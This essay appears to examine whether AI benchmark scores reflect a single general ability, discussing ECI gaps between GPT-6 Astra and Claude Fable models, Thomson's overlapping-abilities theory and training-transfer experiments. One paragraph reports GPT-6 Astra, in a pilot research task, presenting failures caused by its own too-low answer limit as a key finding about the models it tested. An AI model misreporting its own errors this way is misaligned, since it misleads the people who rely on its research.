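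Some of the maths deficit may be a by-product of the software lead, and an index that excludes both domains would settle this. The pattern resembles the "Claudiness" component, in which hard mathematics has a negative weight, but this is only limited support for the pattern because both analyses use many of the same benchmark results.

The lead in software is still good evidence that a developer can push one skill somewhat ahead of the rest, because it has lasted through several generations of models and Anthropic is known to have concentrated on coding. If the gap in maths is really narrowing, that suggests such differences depend on what developers choose to train, rather than on a fixed relationship between the skills.

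### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

In a more recent comparison of two leading models, the one with the higher general index scored lower on software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, a record Math-ECI of 170 and an SWE-ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher SWE-ECI, 167. If a single capability determined all these scores, Astra should have led by about 2 points on software engineering, but it trailed by 3.

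Whether a 5-point discrepancy is more than noise depends on how precise the domain scores are. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible given the intervals for earlier models. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the discrepancy is 1.8 times that, even if the general index contains no error. The 6-point difference between Astra's own maths and software scores is 2.1 times that standard deviation. These results are suggestive, but both use Astra's software score, and the comparison attracted attention because the numbers looked unusual.

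Three gaps are too few for a sign test to be useful. Astra's gaps are +4 in maths and −2 in software, and Fable's is +3 in software. Even if all three had the same sign, the p-value would be 0.25.

The general index also changes when Epoch AI updates it, so both scores in a gap need to come from the same version of the index. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart gave Astra 169 and Fable 5.1 166, increases of 3 and 2 points. Subtracting these new general scores from the earlier software scores would give a gap of −5 instead of −2 for Astra, and +1 instead of +3 for Fable.

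Which sub-skill appears to diverge also depends on the choice of index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on its own general index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. If that index is a fairer measure of the two models overall, Astra's lower software score is expected and the maths score is the unusual one.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested new models on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. The tasks come from specialised data companies, so this is some evidence independent of the benchmark scores behind the ECI. But there are only about 19 tasks per field on average. If the tasks are pass or fail, a model that solves half of 19 has a standard error of 11 percentage points,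 so one field's result alone is weak evidence.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The general index may also leave out a skill, and comparing the index with its own benchmarks cannot reveal that. Epoch AI looked for such omissions by testing models on its own staff's work.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead. On average, their output met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. At the time, Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable on the ECI.

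In the next round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes the two as level on the ECI, with Astra three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

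The change between rounds is more interesting than the gap. Fable's index rose from 166 to 174 between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and its average on Epoch AI's work rose from 65% to 82%. Astra's index rose by about 5 points between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, but its average stayed at 65%. If the tasks and marking were comparable, Astra gained on the benchmarks without getting better at this kind of work. This is a milder form of the pattern that a test for declines is meant to detect, but it is only one change in one model family.

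The difference may arise because, as Hong and colleagues point out, benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. In the October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that few of the benchmarks behind a typical index would penalise.

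The small number of tasks still limits the evidence. If the difference between the two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over eleven tasks would have a standard error of 7.5, and a gap of 17 points would be significant. With a standard deviation of 40, the standard error would be 12, and the gap wouldn't be significant. A sign test could use tasks instead of releases, counting those on which Fable 5.2 did better. Fable 5.2 would have to do better on at least ten of the eleven for the result to be significant at the 5% level, since nine would give a p-value of 0.07.

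## Whether one statistical factor means one underlying ability

Suppose that one factor explained everything that benchmarks have in common. To conclude that AI models have one underlying ability, we would still need three more premises:

1. Only a single shared cause can produce correlations that fit one factor.
2. Whatever explains the differences between AI models also exists inside each model.
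3. It is an ability that works on new tasks, and not just the result of training on many kinds of task.

Correlations between benchmarks don't establish any of these.

### Differences between models and mechanisms inside them

A factor describes how AI models differ from each other. If every model in a sample reads English perfectly, that ability adds nothing to the variance in scores, so factor analysis can't detect it, even though the models would fail nearly every benchmark without it. Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, points out that the factors can therefore change from one generation of models to the next.

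A factor also needn't correspond to a single component. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a statistician's critique of the general factor in human intelligence, describes a factor analysis of ten attributes of cars. The main factor is roughly size. Cars that score high on it are heavier, longer, more powerful and more expensive, and use more fuel. Size describes cars well, but it isn't a part of the car, and an engineer can add horsepower without adding length.

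Psychologists disagree about whether a factor causes anything within a person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor can cause differences in scores between people without causing anything within an individual. According to Borsboom's *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Weinberger objected that any factor that is a cause must act within individuals. Researchers can investigate this more directly in AI than in people, because they can train a copy of a model on one skill and compare it with the original.

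### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds in Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness". In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all these abilities, and scores still rise together.

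Burnham thinks benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Adjusting for release date doesn't settle which world we are in, because even in the contingent world, a developer with more money and computing power could build a model that beats others released at the same time at every skill.

The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Burnham sees "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although they might spend the money even if training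 on one task helped a lot with others.

Forecasts of AI progress depend on why different skills improve together. If they share one underlying ability, a skill that no developer works on should improve anyway. If they improve together only because developers work on all of them, a neglected skill would stand still, and broad progress would last only as long as developers could afford to work on everything.

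### Thomson's overlapping abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can fit one factor without any general ability. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, supposed that each test draws on several small abilities and that different tests have some of these in common. If the abilities are unrelated and vary equally, and a score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses, then

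correlation = number of abilities used by both tests ÷ √(number used by test 1 × number used by test 2)

For example, take four unrelated abilities and four benchmarks that each use three of them:

| | Recalling facts | Arithmetic | Planning | Spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benchmark 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
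| Benchmark 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two benchmarks share two abilities, so every correlation is 2 ÷ √(3 × 3) = 0.67. No ability contributes to all four benchmarks, yet a single factor with a loading of 0.82 on each benchmark reproduces all six correlations exactly. That factor accounts for 67% of the total variance and all of the common variance. If the abilities are normally distributed, Thomson's account and a general factor imply the same distribution of scores, so no sample could be large enough to distinguish them.

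Thomson's own example used 145 dice to represent the abilities behind ten tests, with no die counting towards more than five of the tests. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to simulate the scores of 36 boys. The results met the statistical criterion that Spearman used as proof of a general factor, though Thomson had chosen the overlaps carefully. He stressed that he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping abilities, not that general ability didn't exist.

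Random overlaps can produce the same pattern. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out a later version of the theory, in which each test draws on a random share p of all the abilities. Two tests then have an expected correlation of √(p₁ × p₂), so a test's loading is √p. The four benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would draw on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities.

*g, a Statistical Myth* reports a simulation with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests, but one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical test gave no evidence against a one-factor model (p = 0.71). The 48% was higher than the average of 29% over 1,000 repetitions.

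Tredoux objects that an ability that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, and that the share p is just the loading under another name. This is a fair criticism of the random version as an explanation of human intelligence, but for AI it matters whether developers can improve the pieces separately. In the table above, training that improved only arithmetic would raise scores on benchmarks 1, 2 and 4 and leave benchmark 3 unchanged, whereas raising a single common cause would improve all four. *Measuring mental capacity* similarly concludes that the two theories are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works.

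Positive correlations could also arise without a common cause if skills reinforce each other during learning, as the "mutualism" theory proposes for human intelligence. For example, practice at coding might make a model better at logic, which might make it better at mathematics.

### Intelligence or achievement

Even if there were a single cause, it might not be intelligence. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, and therefore call it "artificial general ability". Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined artificial intelligence in terms of completing novel tasks. By that standard, a model that does well because it has trained on similar questions shows achievement rather than intelligence, like a student who crams for an exam. If some students cram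 harder than others for every exam, marks will correlate across subjects even if all the students are equally intelligent.

Ilić and Gignac discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He proposed that experts write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the easier level, developers could supply data and algorithms after the tests were written. At the harder level, the computer could use only what it already had.

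Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met the harder condition to some extent, because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks themselves. But benchmark questions can still end up in the training data, and developers can still train on very similar questions. Ilić and Gignac also note that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make mistakes that even people of relatively low ability would avoid.

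### Rating tasks on 18 demands

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people much better than AI models. The structure of human abilities is stable, and psychologists spent decades assembling diverse tests. AI models change every few months, and researchers analyse whatever benchmarks are available. The team says this is why different studies have found one, two or three factors, though part of the disagreement comes from the rules for counting factors.

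Researchers can also define abilities in advance instead of inferring them from statistical factors. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote scoring guides for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Two of the 18 cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each guide uses a scale from 0 to "5 or more". A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then estimated 15 models' ability on each scale from how their success rates changed with the level of demand.

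In one of their examples, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict that the model fails, because its second ability is 2 where the question demands 4, and its other abilities can't make up the difference. A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, but its ECI can change when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks.

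The ratings predict individual answers fairly well. Across the 15 models, the AUC (0.5 for guessing) averaged 0.82 for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 for unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that these predictions were better than those of methods that learn directly from the question text. Those methods aren't one-dimensional indices, so the comparison doesn't show how much using 18 abilities improves on using one.

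Defining 18 scales doesn't show that models have 18 separate abilities. Someone could rate cars on 18 attributes and still find that they differ mostly in size. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers then check which ones help predict performance.

The team also thinks that such uneven capabilities are inconsistent with models having only one to three abilities. But both can be true if all the models are uneven in the same way. If every model is better at recalling facts than at reading clocks by the same large margin, that gap produces no factor because it doesn't vary between models.

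### Why one index can still predict well

Epoch AI replies to doubts about summarising capability in a single number by pointing out that the scores predicted from a model's ECI match its actual scores very well. The ECI also predicted METR's time horizons better than a typical benchmark did. These results are good support for the index as a summary but weaker evidence of a single ability, because prediction only requires that skills keep varying together.

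In the table of four unrelated abilities, the average of the four benchmarks correlates at 0.87 with each benchmark, although no ability contributes to all four. *g, a Statistical Myth* similarly argues that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life better than IQ alone, but nobody would think it measured one thing.

Such an index becomes unreliable when a developer changes how the skills vary together. Suppose new training improves a model's arithmetic enough to add 4 points to each of the three benchmarks that use it. The average of all four benchmarks then rises by 3 points. Anyone relying on the average would expect benchmark 3 to have improved too, but it doesn't use arithmetic and its score hasn't changed.

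### The objection about equal intervals

A separate objection is that equal differences on a capability scale may not represent equal differences in capability, even if there is only one ability. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals along one dimension, but the difference in hardness between diamond (10) and corundum (9) is much larger than that between corundum and topaz (8).

If three models have ECIs of 140, 150 and 160, the two gains look equal. But on a scale that doubles with every 10 points of ECI, the models could score 1, 2 and 4, making the second gain twice the first. If we changed the shape of the ECI's S-shaped curve to match, the new scale would predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The ECI's intervals therefore depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same kind of curve, differing only in difficulty and slope.

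Whether the scale has equal intervals affects claims about the pace of progress, such as the finding that the best models now gain 14 points a year, but not the order of the models. Equal intervals also wouldn't prove that capability is one-dimensional. Height and weight are both measured in equal intervals, yet people of the same height can differ in weight.

### Testing models on something unusual

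Burnham proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark (one whose questions the models haven't seen in training) that measures something unusual, and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. A skill that no developer has worked on should barely improve from one model generation to the next in the contingent world, but should improve along with everything else in the deep world.

Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it trained on. The cognitive tests by Haznitrama and colleagues are one candidate for unusual tasks, since they target basic abilities that standard benchmarks don't try to isolate. The near-zero correlation on their image version of Raven's matrices fits the contingent world, but it came from only ten models, and a weakness at reading images could also explain it.

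A high correlation would also be hard to interpret. It would be evidence against the contingent world but not against Thomson's account, because a new test may draw on many of the same small abilities as the old ones.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests comparing expected scores instead of correlations. AI models are easy to retest, so researchers could average many runs to remove most of the noise. If scores depended only on one factor and noise, the models' average scores would lie along a line when plotted with one axis per benchmark. If scores depended on many overlapping abilities, the averages would be scattered. However, a general ability combined with lasting skills specific to each benchmark would also scatter them.

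### Training one skill and measuring the others

Experiments that change one skill are more informative than correlations. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions from a stronger model. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of each kind:

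| | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper gives 60.0 instead of 51.0 for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

The gains from reinforcement learning extended well beyond mathematics, which is hard to explain if improving each skill takes completely unrelated work. But about two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was 9.5 points. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to give a usable answer, because the original model hadn't been trained as an assistant.

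Supervised fine-tuning raised a model's mathematics score by 22 points but lowered its coding score from 29.7 to 21.9. A single ability can't explain skills moving in opposite directions, although the coding score may have fallen because the model became worse at following the required format rather than at coding.

Other experiments found less transfer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems but had little effect on coding or science questions, and it made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

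The effect of training also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. One possible reason is that Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer.

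Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes which strategies a model tends to use. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in Qwen's sampled answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question. Mathematics training would then improve performance on another task if it favours a strategy that also works there, and reduce performance if it makes a strategy that the task needs less likely. As in Thomson's account, tasks overlap in what they draw on, but here improving at one task can make a model worse at another.

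Together these experiments count against both extreme views, that a single ability underlies every skill and that skills are entirely separate. Developers can improve one skill without improving everything, but work on one skill sometimes helps with others. The experiments covered only fairly small open models and short periods of extra training, so they provide little evidence about the much longer initial training on text, which could still produce a broad common ability.

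A better experiment would train many copies of a model, each on a different skill, and compare the gains on the untrained benchmarks with those benchmarks' loadings on the common factor. If training on benchmark 4 in the original worked example raised scores through a single common factor, scores on benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 should rise in the ratio 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, measured in standard deviations. The copies should start from a model that already follows instructions, so that learning to answer in the right format isn't mistaken for transfer.
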